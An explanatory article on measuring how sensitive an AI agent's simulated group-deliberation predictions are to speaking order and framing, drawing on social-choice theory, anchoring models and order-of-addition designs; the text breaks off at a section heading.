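# Measuring Path Sensitivity by Rerunning Simulated Group Deliberations in Permuted Orders

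## Predicting what a group would decide, and when not to trust the prediction

In a simulated deliberation, language models (AI systems that produce text) each play one member of a group and discuss a question until they reach a decision. An AI agent (a system that takes actions for people) can use such a discussion to predict what its group would want in a case that the group's instructions don't cover. But the prediction may depend on an incidental detail of the discussion, such as who spoke first. A fairly simple check is to rerun the discussion several times with such details changed and see how much the answers vary. If they vary widely, the agent should ask the real group.

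For example, a committee of five people might give small grants to community groups in their town. They meet every three months, and between meetings an AI agent handles applications under the committee's written rules. One rule restricts grants to organisations with at least two years of activity. A youth theatre applies. It registered eleven months ago, when two drama clubs merged, each of which had run for about ten years. The rules don't mention mergers. The agent can fund the theatre, decline it, or ask the committee.

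Asking the committee is the safe choice, but it takes up the time of five volunteers, and the theatre may lose its hall while it waits. An agent that asked about every gap would also save the committee very little work. But if the agent guesses wrong, it either spends money against the committee's wishes or turns away an applicant the committee would have liked. So it makes sense for the agent to try a prediction first, provided it can tell which predictions it can act on.

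### How a simulated deliberation works

The simulation uses a persona for each member, which is a description that a language model receives so that it speaks as that person. The treasurer's persona might include her votes at past meetings, some remarks from the minutes, and her worry about groups that fold within a year. The agent's software sends a model this persona with the rules and the application, and prompts it to contribute to the discussion. The software adds the reply to a shared transcript, then sends the transcript and the next member's persona to a model. A round ends when all five have spoken. After a few rounds, each simulated member votes, and the committee's usual voting rule determines the decision. A single model can play all five members because each request includes the persona of the member who is speaking.

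In sequential deliberation, members speak one after another, and each sees what came before. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, simulated a debate among six personas, three on each side of a policy question. In each of three rounds, every persona received the full log and spoke once, in random order. The software polled each persona before the debate and after every round, and kept the votes private by never adding them to the conversation. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, ran longer discussions, with five agents and 20 rounds. Each agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions and a window of earlier arguments (15 by default). It returned its own argument and a line of numbers giving its preferences among three policy options.

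In some designs, the speaking order can't be set in advance. In *OpenIIR* (2026), a simulation platform for research, a moderator model picks who speaks next at each turn and can close a round early. In the group chat of *CollabSim* (2026), simulated participants choose among candidates for a role. They are instructed to speak when they have something useful to add, and to vote only before and after the discussion. The speaking order in such designs depends partly on the discussion, so varying it requires overruling the moderator or fixing the turns. A fixed sequence is an easier starting point for the grants agent, though real meetings are probably more like the chat.

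### Why one run is weak evidence

Suppose the agent runs the discussion once. The treasurer opens with her worry about groups that fold, the next two speakers respond to that worry, and the committee declines by three votes to two. If another member had opened with the clubs' ten years of work, the others might have discussed that instead. Later speakers respond to what was said earlier, so an early difference can grow, but it can also die out, and nobody can tell which from a single transcript.

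Shimao and colleagues tested how much a simulated committee's decision depends on the way a scenario is presented. They removed chance from the simulation by always using the model's most probable next word and fixing every other source of randomness, so exact reruns came out identical. They then ran 20 versions of each of 12 policy scenarios: the original, ten rephrasings with the same meaning, and nine that differed only in formatting. The committee's final decision often changed from one version to another. They measured this fragility as one minus the share of the most common decision, so a value of 0.60 means that the most common decision appeared in only 40% of the versions. When the same agents judged independently, without discussion, the decision was often less fragile, though not in every scenario. Some of the sensitivity therefore comes from the individual model, and discussion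 tends to add to it.

Committees built on a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, varied between runs even with identical inputs and the randomness setting at zero. When the researchers cut the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to three, runs diverged less in all four scenarios tested, which fits the idea that small differences carry forward through the transcript.

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, two of the same researchers (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) later found places where the model's two most probable next words were nearly tied, and nudged the model's internal state there. The nudge changed the text that followed in 604 of 5,120 trials, compared with none of 2,560 trials at places where the most probable word was well ahead. They followed 15 of the changed discussions to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, and the final decision changed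 in three. This shows that a change at a single word can alter a simulated group's decision, but because the researchers selected those 15 discussions, the result can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The experiments without randomness used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was old by late 2026. A stronger model playing the grants committee might well give steadier decisions, but the agent would have to check that. Repeating an identical simulation can't check it, because without randomness every rerun gives the same decision, however fragile that decision is.

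### Changing the path and running it again

The agent can vary the things that shouldn't matter while keeping the facts of the application and the five members the same. It changes the order in which members speak, who presents which argument, and the wording of the question ("should we make an exception for this theatre?" or "does this theatre meet the two-year rule?"). It runs the discussion for, say, 20 such combinations and counts the decisions. If 19 end in funding, the agent has reason to fund the theatre and tell the committee afterwards. If 11 end in funding and nine in refusal, it asks the committee. The cutoff between those two cases depends on how bad a wrong guess would be and how much trouble it is to ask.

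A decision process has *path dependence* if its outcome changes with the order in which people speak or take matters up, a property that social choice theorists have defined formally. *Path sensitivity* is how much the outcome of a deliberation changes when the order, the speakers or the framing change but the facts and members stay the same. *Framing* is how someone words or presents the question, including which option they treat as the default. For example, "refuse unless three members want to fund" and "fund unless three members object" are equivalent if all five members vote, but they may lead the same five people to different answers.

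*Spread* is a number that measures how much final outcomes vary across a set of reruns. Part of it is *rerun noise*, the variation between reruns with identical inputs, which arises because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Rerun noise can look just like an effect of order. Suppose the agent tries two orders, ten runs each, and half of the 20 runs end in funding. If all ten runs with the treasurer first end in refusal and all ten with another member first end in funding, the order settles the outcome. If each order gives five refusals and five approvals, there is no sign that the order matters, and the simulation is close to a coin toss. The spread is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the agent has to repeat each order several times rather than run 20 different combinations once each.

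### Spread, muddle and distance

There is an argument against the agent following a majority of 11 out of 20, and it predates language models of this kind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal people should give to a machine far more intelligent than they are. His answer starts from the difference between a person's decision and their volition, which is roughly what they would choose if they knew the facts. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then his decision is box A and his volition is box B. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, as far as those wishes agree.

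Yudkowsky named three quantities that affect how far one can trust such an extrapolation, though he admitted they were ad hoc. Spread is the degree to which the extrapolated wish becomes "unpredictable, intractable, or random". For example, a person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana after getting it but would complain if they didn't get it. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It is short if they would readily agree and long if they would find the result incomprehensible.

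Rerunning the grants discussion shows how much the group's decision varies, but not whether the members' views are muddled. All 20 runs might end in funding, and the members might still complain at the next meeting that the agent had bent the rule, even though they would have called it pedantic if it had refused.

Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating people's wishes has to include their interactions with each other, because people predictably interact and their wishes develop as they do. He also thought social interaction was probably intractable to predict, and gave this as his reason for talking about calculating the spread.

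On his account, when high spread makes the course of humankind unpredictable, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. When spread and muddle grow too high, a young AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, quotes him making this point in terms of attractors, the places where an extrapolation tends to end up. If there are several, the system should keep acceptable avenues open and "not try to decide itself".

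That is a decent reply to the objection about the majority of 11. If the simulation is any good and its runs still reach two different outcomes, there may be no fact about what the committee wants until it takes up the case. An agent that picked the more common outcome would be making the decision for the committee. The real committee may be just as sensitive to who speaks first, so asking it may be, in a sense, just one more run, but its five members have the authority to decide and the agent doesn't. Until they meet, the agent can keep both options open by setting the money aside and telling the theatre when the meeting is.

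Yudkowsky also wanted spread to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no", so that stopping an action because of predicted regret would take less evidence than starting one because of predicted approval. (Later in the same paper he demoted his rules about influence to auxiliary ones.) This asymmetry doesn't fit grants neatly, because refusing the theatre a grant is also an action, and possibly a more harmful one than funding it.

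The 2004 proposal is far more ambitious than anything a grants agent needs. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, presents it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI and a bad choice for anyone's first attempt. The grants agent only has to predict what the five committee members would say at their next meeting, without simulating them as wiser or better people. This requires little extrapolation, and the agent can check its prediction by asking them, which nobody can do with the idealised wishes of humanity. Arbital also gives an example closer to this scale, in which a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. The helper brings lemonade because the friend would want it on seeing the shelf.

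Another example there is close to a test of framing. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could try to predict what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. If the prediction varies wildly with how one explains the circle, the helper can fall back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose. A system built on Yudkowsky's plan can mostly leave alone the matters on which people's wishes don't cohere, but the grants agent has to answer the theatre's application.

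### Leike's simulated mini-publics

By 2023 language models were good enough for Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, to propose a practical version. *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) suggested using language models to imitate deliberative democracy, in which a small random sample of the public (a mini-public) studies a question, debates it and decides. Leike regarded this as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, although the simulation would represent people's present values and not improved ones.

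The plan begins with questions about values, such as how a chatbot should respond on a contested topic. People of varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants helping on the facts, and the project records the discussions and results. Each participant might also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. Developers then train a language model to imitate the participants using these texts. For a new question, copies of the model hold a discussion, each given a different background text, and a rule such as a vote turns the discussion into an answer.

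A reasonably representative mini-public takes weeks or months and, by Leike's estimate, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while AI developers face millions of small questions about values. He wanted a cheap approximation for those questions, with people still involved in every important decision. In one of his examples, a ChatGPT user who objects to a reply can press a button to start a simulated mini-public, and if the verdict goes against the reply, the case can go to human reviewers. Yudkowsky's rule would instead bring people in when the simulation's conclusion is unstable, which is the trigger the grants agent needs.

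Leike wanted to track how robust the simulated decisions are by rerunning a deliberation with participants of different backgrounds. This changes the committee's members, and a different committee may properly reach a different decision. The grants agent's check on the theatre's application is similar, but it keeps the same five members and changes only the path. Leike also touched on the path when he considered simulated participants who know nothing about a topic and may not even know what to ask. They would need help getting started, and he wondered how to give it without pushing them onto one trajectory that shapes the final decision.

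He thought the most telling test of the whole arrangement was whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decisions as a real one. This is also the most expensive test, because someone has to convene the real mini-public. Comparing against a committee of five that already meets every three months is much cheaper.

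## Why the order of discussion can change a group's decision: formal results

A group of perfectly consistent people can reach different decisions when they discuss things in different orders, because of how they combine their views. An agent therefore can't assume that every effect of order in its reruns comes from bad simulation. Some of the formal work on this varies the order in which a group settles questions, and some varies the order in which its members speak.

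### Deciding one question at a time

In *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, List (2004) studied sequences of decisions on connected questions, where earlier decisions constrain later ones. List (2002), a working paper with the same title, contains the full proofs.

In the model, a person or group has an initial disposition on each proposition (a statement one can accept or reject). This is the answer they would give if they considered that proposition on its own. For a group, it could be the majority's answer. They take up the propositions in some order, called a decision path. If their earlier decisions logically settle the next proposition, they accept what follows, even against their initial disposition. Otherwise they follow the disposition. List called this the priority-to-the-past rule.

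The rule suits a court that follows precedent, or a government that would lose credibility by breaking a promise. It suits a grants committee less well, since its members could reopen an earlier vote if they noticed a contradiction. List mentioned rules that allow such revisions but didn't analyse them.

### Three members, six orders

Suppose only the chair, the secretary and the treasurer turn up to discuss the youth theatre. They agree that it should get a grant if two things are true, and not otherwise:

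- p: the years before the drama clubs merged count towards the two-year rule.
- q: the theatre's budget is realistic.

The chair accepts both p and q. The secretary accepts p but doubts the budget. The treasurer thinks the budget is fine but won't count the earlier years. So two of the three accept p, two accept q, and two reject "p and q" and therefore the grant. The majority's positions are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Legal scholars call this pattern the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when three judges decide a case.

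Now the committee votes on the three questions one at a time, under the priority-to-the-past rule.

| Order of questions | First decision | Second decision | Third decision, forced by the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, grant | accept p | accept q | approve the grant | Fund |
| q, p, grant | accept q | accept p | approve the grant | Fund |
| p, grant, q | accept p | refuse the grant | reject q | Refuse because of the budget |
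| grant, p, q | refuse the grant | accept p | reject q | Refuse because of the budget |
| q, grant, p | accept q | refuse the grant | reject p | Refuse because of the theatre's age |
| grant, q, p | refuse the grant | accept q | reject p | Refuse because of the theatre's age |

The six orders give three outcomes, each produced by two of the orders. In every order, the committee follows its majority on the first two questions and overrules it on whichever question comes last. Nobody changes their mind and nothing is random, so rerunning the same order always gives the same result.

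An agent that recorded only whether the theatre got money would count two orders for funding and four for refusal. It would miss the reason for each refusal, which matters to the theatre because it can fix a budget and reapply, but can only wait to get older. Taking the most common answer to each question reproduces the original contradiction, since across the six orders the committee accepts p four times, accepts q four times and refuses the grant four times.

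The same thing can happen with all five members present. If one member accepts both statements, two accept only p, and two accept only q, then p and q each pass three to two, but the grant fails four to one.

### Which views make the order matter

List distinguished between strong and weak path dependence. In the strong form, the group accepts a proposition on one path and its negation on another, as in the table. In the weak form, the outcomes differ but need not contradict each other. For example, one path may settle a question that another leaves open.

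His first result identifies the dispositions that produce each form. Dispositions are *strongly consistent* if everything the person or group is disposed to accept could be true at once. List proved that strong path dependence on a proposition occurs if and only if the dispositions violate strong consistency with respect to it, meaning that one consistent set of accepted statements implies the proposition and another implies its negation. Starting the path with the first set leads to the proposition, and starting it with the second leads to the negation. Conversely, a path can only lead to a proposition that some of the initial dispositions imply, so if both a proposition and its negation are reachable, the dispositions must conflict.

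Dispositions are *deductively closed* if they include everything that follows from any consistent set of them. When dispositions are strongly consistent, no two paths can lead to contradictory decisions, but weak path dependence occurs if and only if deductive closure fails. Suppose the five-member committee needs four votes to accept or reject anything. Four members accept p and four accept q, but only three accept both. If the committee votes on p and q first, it accepts both, which commits it to the grant. If it votes on the grant first, the vote is three to two in favor, so it neither approves nor refuses the grant.

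In principle, a person can keep the order of discussion from changing their conclusions by holding consistent views and accepting what follows from them. All three committee members do this, yet the committee's decision still depends on the order.

### When groups can't avoid it

List's second result is that no fair way of counting votes solves the problem in general. He assumed the following:

- Members may hold any combination of views, as long as each member's views are complete and consistent.
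- Every member counts equally.
- The process ends with an answer to every question.

The model also uses the same rule for every statement, and that rule sets the group's disposition based only on which members accept the statement. Under these conditions, every rule produces path dependence for some combination of members' views.

The three-member committee shows why. The statements "p", "q" and "not both" each have exactly two supporters, so a rule that counts everyone equally must accept all three or reject all three. Either result is contradictory. The three statements cannot all be true, and if the group rejects "not both", it must accept "p and q" even though it has rejected p and rejected q.

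The theorem guarantees only that some combinations of views make the majorities clash, and doesn't show how common those combinations are. If each of three members were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on p and q, the majorities would clash in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. With five members, they would clash in 150 of 1,024 cases, or about 15%. Real members don't pick their views at random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

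Each way to avoid this problem gives up one of the conditions. If a group accepts only what all its members accept, the order becomes irrelevant, but many questions stay undecided. Requiring a large enough supermajority (four of five, for these three questions) prevents contradictory outcomes, but not the gap in the four-vote example. Letting one member decide everything also works.

The order of discussion also has no effect when an odd number of members can be lined up, say from lenient to strict, so that on every question those who accept are on one side and those who reject are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose views are consistent. The chair, secretary and treasurer can't be lined up this way because the secretary and the treasurer object to different things. An agent might therefore expect reruns to vary less for a committee split between strict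 and lenient members than for one whose members have unrelated objections.

In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) later allowed the threshold, or number of votes needed, to vary from one statement to another. For instance, the three-member committee could require all three votes to accept p, q or the grant, but only one vote to reject any of them. The order would then stop mattering, but any member could block any grant. They proved that sequential voting with such thresholds is path-independent only if the same thresholds, applied to all the questions at once, would give rational collective judgments. For some sets of closely connected questions, no thresholds can guarantee rational judgments.

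### Who sets the agenda

List's third result, on manipulation, is that whoever chooses the order may be able to choose the outcome when a decision is path-dependent. A chair can get the theatre grant approved by putting it last, or refused by putting it first or second. A chair who wants it refused can also choose the official reason.

In List's example, adapted from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three ministers decide on spending and taxes. Each wants to increase a different two of the education, health and defence budgets, so each increase has majority support. All three ministers oppose a tax rise, and all agree that increasing all three budgets would require one. If they vote on tax first, they reject the rise, increase the education and health budgets, and then have to refuse the defence increase. If they vote on the budgets first, they approve all three increases and then have to raise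 taxes.

Fixing the order in advance doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the ministers vote on tax, education, health and defence, in that order. The minister who wants more for health and defence, but cares most about defence, can vote against health so that it fails and leaves room for defence. List proved that nobody can gain from a false vote when the outcome is the same in every order, provided that an extra vote for a statement never counts against it and that members prefer outcomes closer to their own views. Path dependence makes such a gain possible but doesn't guarantee that any single member can achieve it.

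An agent that simulates one order and acts on the result is in the agenda setter's position, even if it has no stake in the outcome. It can check all six orders of three questions, but ten questions have 3,628,800 orders. Baumeister, Boes and Weishaupt, in *Complexity of Sequential Rules in Judgment Aggregation*, studied how hard it is to compute whether some order, or every order, leads to a given set of judgments. These problems are harder than finding the outcome of one order, which is already hard in the worst case because each step involves checking whether the earlier decisions settle the next question. A few questions about a theatre are far from the worst case, but for a long agenda the agent will have to sample the orders.

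### Framing as a change of order

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, argued that rewording a question has the same structure as rearranging an agenda. They applied List's model to one person who works through some background considerations before deciding a main question. On their account, the question's wording affects which considerations the person takes up first, and those then constrain the answer.

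They illustrated this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. One group of subjects read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second.

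Gold and List supposed that a person might hold two principles. One is that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved, which favours the certain programme. The other is that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death, which favours the gamble. Both sound reasonable alone, so the person may never have noticed that they conflict here. If the wording is about saving lives, the person thinks of the first principle and chooses the certain programme before considering the second. Wording about deaths brings the second principle to mind first, so the person chooses the gamble.

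A framing effect therefore has a logical and an empirical condition. Logically, two decision paths must lead the person to opposite answers, which by List's theorem happens only if the person's dispositions are inconsistent on that question. Empirically, two different wordings must cause the person to follow those two paths.

The empirical condition is the weaker part of the account, and Gold and List said it needed more research. They had some evidence from a related effect. People often prefer to play a gamble with a good chance of a small prize, yet ask a higher price for one with a poor chance of a big prize. In an experiment by Schkade and Johnson, people who reversed their preferences spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when they set prices for the gambles than when they chose between them. That fits the idea that the task changes what people attend to, although looking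 at something for longer isn't the same as considering it first. The account also doesn't predict which rewordings of a new question will matter.

Still, it gives the grants agent a reason to vary the wording as well as the order. A committee member might believe both that the committee shouldn't bend its rules for one applicant and that it shouldn't punish clubs for merging. The question "Should we make an exception for this theatre?" brings the first belief to mind, while "Should these clubs lose their eligibility because they merged?" brings up the second. If every rerun opened with the first question, the agent could shuffle the speakers many times and never find out what the group would have decided if asked the second.

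### The pull of the first speaker

In List's model, the members' views never change. In a real discussion, people also influence each other, so it may matter who speaks first. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's *Anchoring in Deliberations* (2018) models a group that has to agree on a number, such as the size of a grant. Members speak in a fixed order over several rounds. After each one speaks, all the others revise their estimates before the next person speaks.

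How far listeners move depends on how reliable they think the speaker is. The model has three levels of reliability: low, medium and high. Members know their own level and estimate everyone else's, with errors that shrink from round to round. The updating rules are as follows:

- If the speaker seems to be at the listener's own level, the listener moves halfway towards the speaker's number.
- If the speaker seems one level lower, the listener moves a quarter of the way.
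- If the speaker seems one level higher, the listener moves three quarters of the way and also moves up to the speaker's level.
- A high-level listener ignores a speaker who seems to be at the low level.
- A low-level listener adopts the number of a speaker who seems to be at the high level, and moves up to that level too.

These rules come from a philosophical debate about how to respond when someone equally competent disagrees with you. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad followed the view that you should meet in the middle, which they acknowledged is controversial.

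When all members regard each other as equals, only the halfway rule applies, and the result is exact. The group converges on a weighted average of the initial estimates, in which each speaker has half the weight of the one before. With five members, the weights are 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31, so the first speaker has slightly more weight than the other four combined.

Suppose the treasurer wants to give the theatre £1,000 and the other four committee members want to give £2,000. The simple average is £1,800, but the committee settles on about £1,484 if the treasurer speaks first and about £1,968 if she speaks last. If the theatre needs £1,700 to keep its hall, the grant is large enough when she speaks last but not when she speaks first.

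Hartmann and Rafiee Rad called the members of this model boundedly rational because they follow sensible rules but sort people into only three levels. No member is stubborn or inattentive. The first speaker's advantage remains even if listeners give their own views slightly more weight than the speaker's.

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad used simulations to study groups with mixed reliability, with 100,000 runs per setting, and measured how often the final number was closest to the first speaker's initial estimate. The anchoring effect appeared even when the first speaker had a reliability of 0.6 and everyone else 0.9. A highly reliable member had a much smaller effect when speaking in the middle or at the end than when speaking first. Using seven or ten levels of reliability weakened the effect when the first speaker was much less reliable than the others, but didn't remove it.

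### Speaking first compared with other advantages

The grants committee has to choose between options, not just agree on a number. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, describes a similar model in which members rank three options, with ties allowed. Each member starts with one of the 13 possible rankings, chosen at random. The groups had 3 to 99 members, who spoke in a fixed order for up to about five rounds.

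After each announcement, every listener moves to a ranking that is as close as possible to both their own ranking and the speaker's. More exactly, the listener picks the ranking r that minimises

√(w · d(speaker's ranking, r)² + (1 − w) · d(own ranking, r)²),

where d is the distance between two rankings and w is the speaker's weight, a number between 0 and 1 that represents social influence. The simulation draws each member's weight at random, and all the listeners use the same weight for a given speaker. At the end, majority votes on each pair of options produce the group's ranking.

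Rafiee Rad and colleagues then measured how far the group's final ranking was from each member's initial one, as a percentage of the largest possible distance. Speaking first brought the group's ranking closer to a member's initial one by 21.7 percentage points on average, while having the most influence brought it closer by only 2.4 points.

The popularity of the first speaker's opinion had little effect on how close the final ranking was to members' initial rankings, because an average of only 7.7% of members in the simulated groups shared that opinion, and the share didn't vary much. If everyone shared it rather than nobody, the final ranking would be 21.2 points closer on average. Homogeneity, the similarity of members' initial rankings, also had a small effect. An increase of one standard deviation brought the final ranking 0.9 points closer and slightly reduced the first speaker's advantage.

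These averages include many large groups, which makes influence look less important than it would be on a small committee. In groups of three, the group's ranking was at least as close to the most influential member's initial ranking as to anyone else's in 63.6% of runs. The same was true for the first speaker in 54% of runs. In groups of seven, the most influential member's figure fell to 32.2%, below the first speaker's. A committee of five falls between these sizes, so the agent shouldn't assume that order matters more than influence there.

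Speaking first also helped members more when they had more influence. Members with the most influence gained 41.1 points from speaking first, while those with no influence gained nothing. In groups of 51, the advantage over speaking last was 21.7 points for the first speaker, 10.5 for the second, 4.8 for the third and 1.5 for the fourth, with no difference after that.

Rafiee Rad and colleagues explained that the effect arises because only the first speaker announces an original opinion. The second speaker has already moved towards the first, the third has moved twice, and so on. They argued that reshuffling the speakers in each round wouldn't help much, because by the second round everyone has moved towards the first speaker. Splitting the group into smaller ones, or having members wait before they update, might help more, but they tested neither idea. Their model leaves out the exchange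 of reasons, which is a large omission in a model of deliberation. They suspected that early reasons would have the same advantage as early opinions.

In these simulations, discussion made the members' rankings fit better along a single dimension, the kind of orderly disagreement that helps a group avoid incoherent majorities in List's model. This effect was strongest in the runs with the most anchoring, so some of it may come from everyone moving towards whoever spoke first.

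### Spread without a faulty simulator

A wide spread of outcomes can be a true property of the group. Even a perfect simulation of the chair, the secretary and the treasurer would give three different outcomes over the six orders, with each outcome occurring in two of them. A developer who adjusted the software until every order gave the same outcome would make the simulation less accurate.

Path sensitivity doesn't always make a group's decision unpredictable. If the committee's standing agenda always puts the grant last, the agent can simulate that order and correctly predict that the theatre will get its money. But the decision depends as much on the agenda as on the members' views. As List noted, when the outcome depends on the path, the choice of path needs a justification, and the committee may never have thought about why the grant comes last.

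The theory doesn't settle how large these effects are in practice. List's theorems establish that order matters for some combinations of views, but not how often real groups hold them. In the models of speaking order, the size of the effect depends heavily on how readily people change their opinions. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues had listeners give at least as much weight to their own opinion as to the speaker's, the advantage of speaking first fell from 21.7 points to 4.7 on the same measure of distance. Only experiments with people can show which figure is closer to real meetings. In 2018, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad reported that an intensive search had found no established empirical evidence for the effect they were modelling, only anecdotes and some hints from research on company boards.

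## Choosing which orders, speakers and framings to rerun

Suppose the agent wants to vary everything that shouldn't matter in the theatre discussion. Five members can speak in 120 orders. If they have four arguments between them, these can come up in 24 orders, and the agent has three ways to word the question. That gives 120 × 24 × 3 = 8,640 combinations. A discussion with three rounds and a final vote takes 20 calls to a language model, so running every combination once would take 172,800 calls for a decision about one small grant. This assumes the speaking order stays the same in every round. If it can change, the speaking order alone has about 1.7 million possibilities over three rounds.

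The agent has to pick a few orders, speakers and framings to rerun. Statisticians have studied how to choose orders in chemistry and drug research, where results can depend on the order in which researchers add ingredients or give drugs. Lin and Peng's *Order-of-addition experiments* traces such experiments back to Ronald Fisher's account of a lady who could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Testing every order soon becomes too expensive, so researchers often test a random sample.

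The agent can borrow the chemists' methods, but the set of orders that is ideal for chemists may not suit it, because they usually want to find the best order and the agent is measuring how much the outcomes vary.

### Ten pairs instead of 120 orders

The most common model in this field, the pairwise ordering model, assumes that only the relative order of each pair matters:

E(c) = b₀ + Σ b_jk z_jk(c)

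Here E(c) is the expected outcome, such as the number of votes for funding, when the members speak in order c. The sum runs over all pairs of members. For each pair, z_jk is +1 if j speaks before k and −1 otherwise, and b_jk is the strength of the effect of that pair's order on the outcome. The constant b₀ is the average outcome over all orders. Five speakers form ten pairs, so the model has 11 numbers to estimate instead of 120 separate averages.

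Suppose the coefficient for the treasurer speaking before the secretary is −0.4 votes. If the two speak consecutively, swapping them changes no other pair's order, so the expected vote changes by 0.8. If other members speak between them, the swap also changes the order of several other pairs.

The model treats a pair of speakers the same way whether they speak back to back or at opposite ends of the round. *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (Peng, Mukerjee and Lin, 2018) lets the pair's effect fade with distance, for example to half its strength when one person speaks in between. *Regression Models for Order-of-Addition Experiments* (Piepho and Williams, 2021) describes a version that counts only who comes immediately before whom, which takes 20 numbers for five speakers. Either could suit a committee, since members may mostly answer the last speaker or may keep an early argument in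 mind throughout.

### When the first place matters most

Yang, Sun and Xu (2020), in *A Component-Position Model, Analysis and Design for Order-of-Addition Experiments*, proposed a model with a separate effect for each speaker in each absolute position. For five speakers, the model has 17 parameters.

This is a better match for first-speaker bias. In the anchoring example based on Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, where the treasurer wants to give £1,000 and the others £2,000, the grant depends only on her place in the order. The pairwise model can only fit a straight line to that pattern:

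| Treasurer's place | Grant | Best fit of the pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| First | £1,484 | £1,568 |
| Second | £1,742 | £1,684 |
| Third | £1,871 | £1,800 |
| Fourth | £1,935 | £1,916 |
| Fifth | £1,968 | £2,032 |

When the treasurer speaks second, the pairwise model wrongly predicts a grant of less than the £1,700 the theatre needs to keep its hall. When she speaks last, it predicts a larger grant than any member wanted.

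Both models can predict real data poorly. Stokes and Xu (2022), in *A Position-Based Approach for Design and Analysis of Order-of-Addition Experiments*, tested them on two experiments that gave lymphoma drugs in different orders. They measured predictive R², roughly the share of the variation in new results that a model can predict. With four drugs, the pairwise model scored 0.67 and the position model 0.54. With five drugs, the scores fell to 0.20 and 0.09. A model that let the positions of different drugs interact, trimmed to eight terms, scored 0.68 on the five-drug data.

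Discussions are probably at least as complicated as drug sequences, so the agent shouldn't rely on any one of these models. Piepho and Williams suggest averaging the predictions of several, with more weight on those that fit better, and *Synthesis of Order-of-Addition Models* (Mee, 2024) provides tests for whether a model fits at all. The agent can count how many runs end in funding without a model, so the models are more useful for deciding which orders to run.

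### Balanced sets and random ones

Voelkel (2017), in *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments*, searched for small sets of orders that keep the balance of the full set. Every pair has to split evenly, and any two pairs have to combine in the same proportions as they do across all the orders. For five speakers, numbered 0 to 4, he found a set of 12:

04213, 04312, 10324, 12304, 14023, 14320, 20314, 24013, 24310, 30214, 34012, 34210

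Each member speaks before each other member in exactly six of these 12 orders. Peng and colleagues proved that if the pairwise model holds, such a set gives as much information per run as all 120 orders, and that no other set gives more. An agent that can run 120 discussions could therefore run each of the 12 orders ten times, which would also provide the repeats needed to separate order effects from rerun noise. Random sets can be much worse. According to Lin and Peng, a random set of the smallest possible size (11 orders for five speakers) usually isn't enough to estimate all the pair effects.

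However, number 4 never speaks first in this set, but second in eight orders and last in the other four. If the treasurer is number 4, the grant comes to £1,742 eight times and £1,968 four times, and the theatre keeps its hall in every run. The agent would conclude that the order doesn't affect whether the theatre keeps its hall, although the theatre loses it in the 24 of the 120 possible orders in which the treasurer speaks first. Twelve orders drawn at random would include at least one of these about 93% of the time. So a set that is ideal for estimating pair effects can still be worse than a random one at finding the outcome that matters here.

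Yang and colleagues' position model has its own balanced sets of orders, called component orthogonal arrays, in which every two members fill every two places equally often. For five speakers, the smallest has 20 orders. One can be built by seating the members around a table, choosing who starts, and moving round in steps of one, two, three or four seats until everyone has spoken. With members A to E and A starting, this gives ABCDE, ACEBD, ADBEC and AEDCB. Repeating this for each of the five possible starters gives all 20 orders. Each member speaks first in four of them, and within any pair, each member speaks before the other in ten.

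The 20 orders also divide into four Latin squares, one for each step size. Each square contains five orders, and every member takes each place once across them. *A general construction method for component orthogonal arrays* points out that researchers can run the squares one after another and may not need them all. The agent could run one square, then run another only if the result is still unclear.

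Even a single square can do better than random sampling. In the anchoring example, any square puts the treasurer in each place once, so the average grant is £1,800 and one run in five falls below £1,700, exactly as in the full set. With five random orders, the average is typically off by about £79, and there is a 33% chance that the treasurer never speaks first. The example overstates the square's advantage, because there is no rerun noise and only one member's place matters.

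The usual formulas for statistical error assume random sampling, which also can't have a hidden gap like the one for number 4. The agent can get some of the benefit by drawing lots to assign members their numbers or letters. With Voelkel's 12 orders, that still leaves a one in five chance that the treasurer never speaks first, so the 20 orders are safer for a discussion that anyone may open.

### Spreading the orders apart

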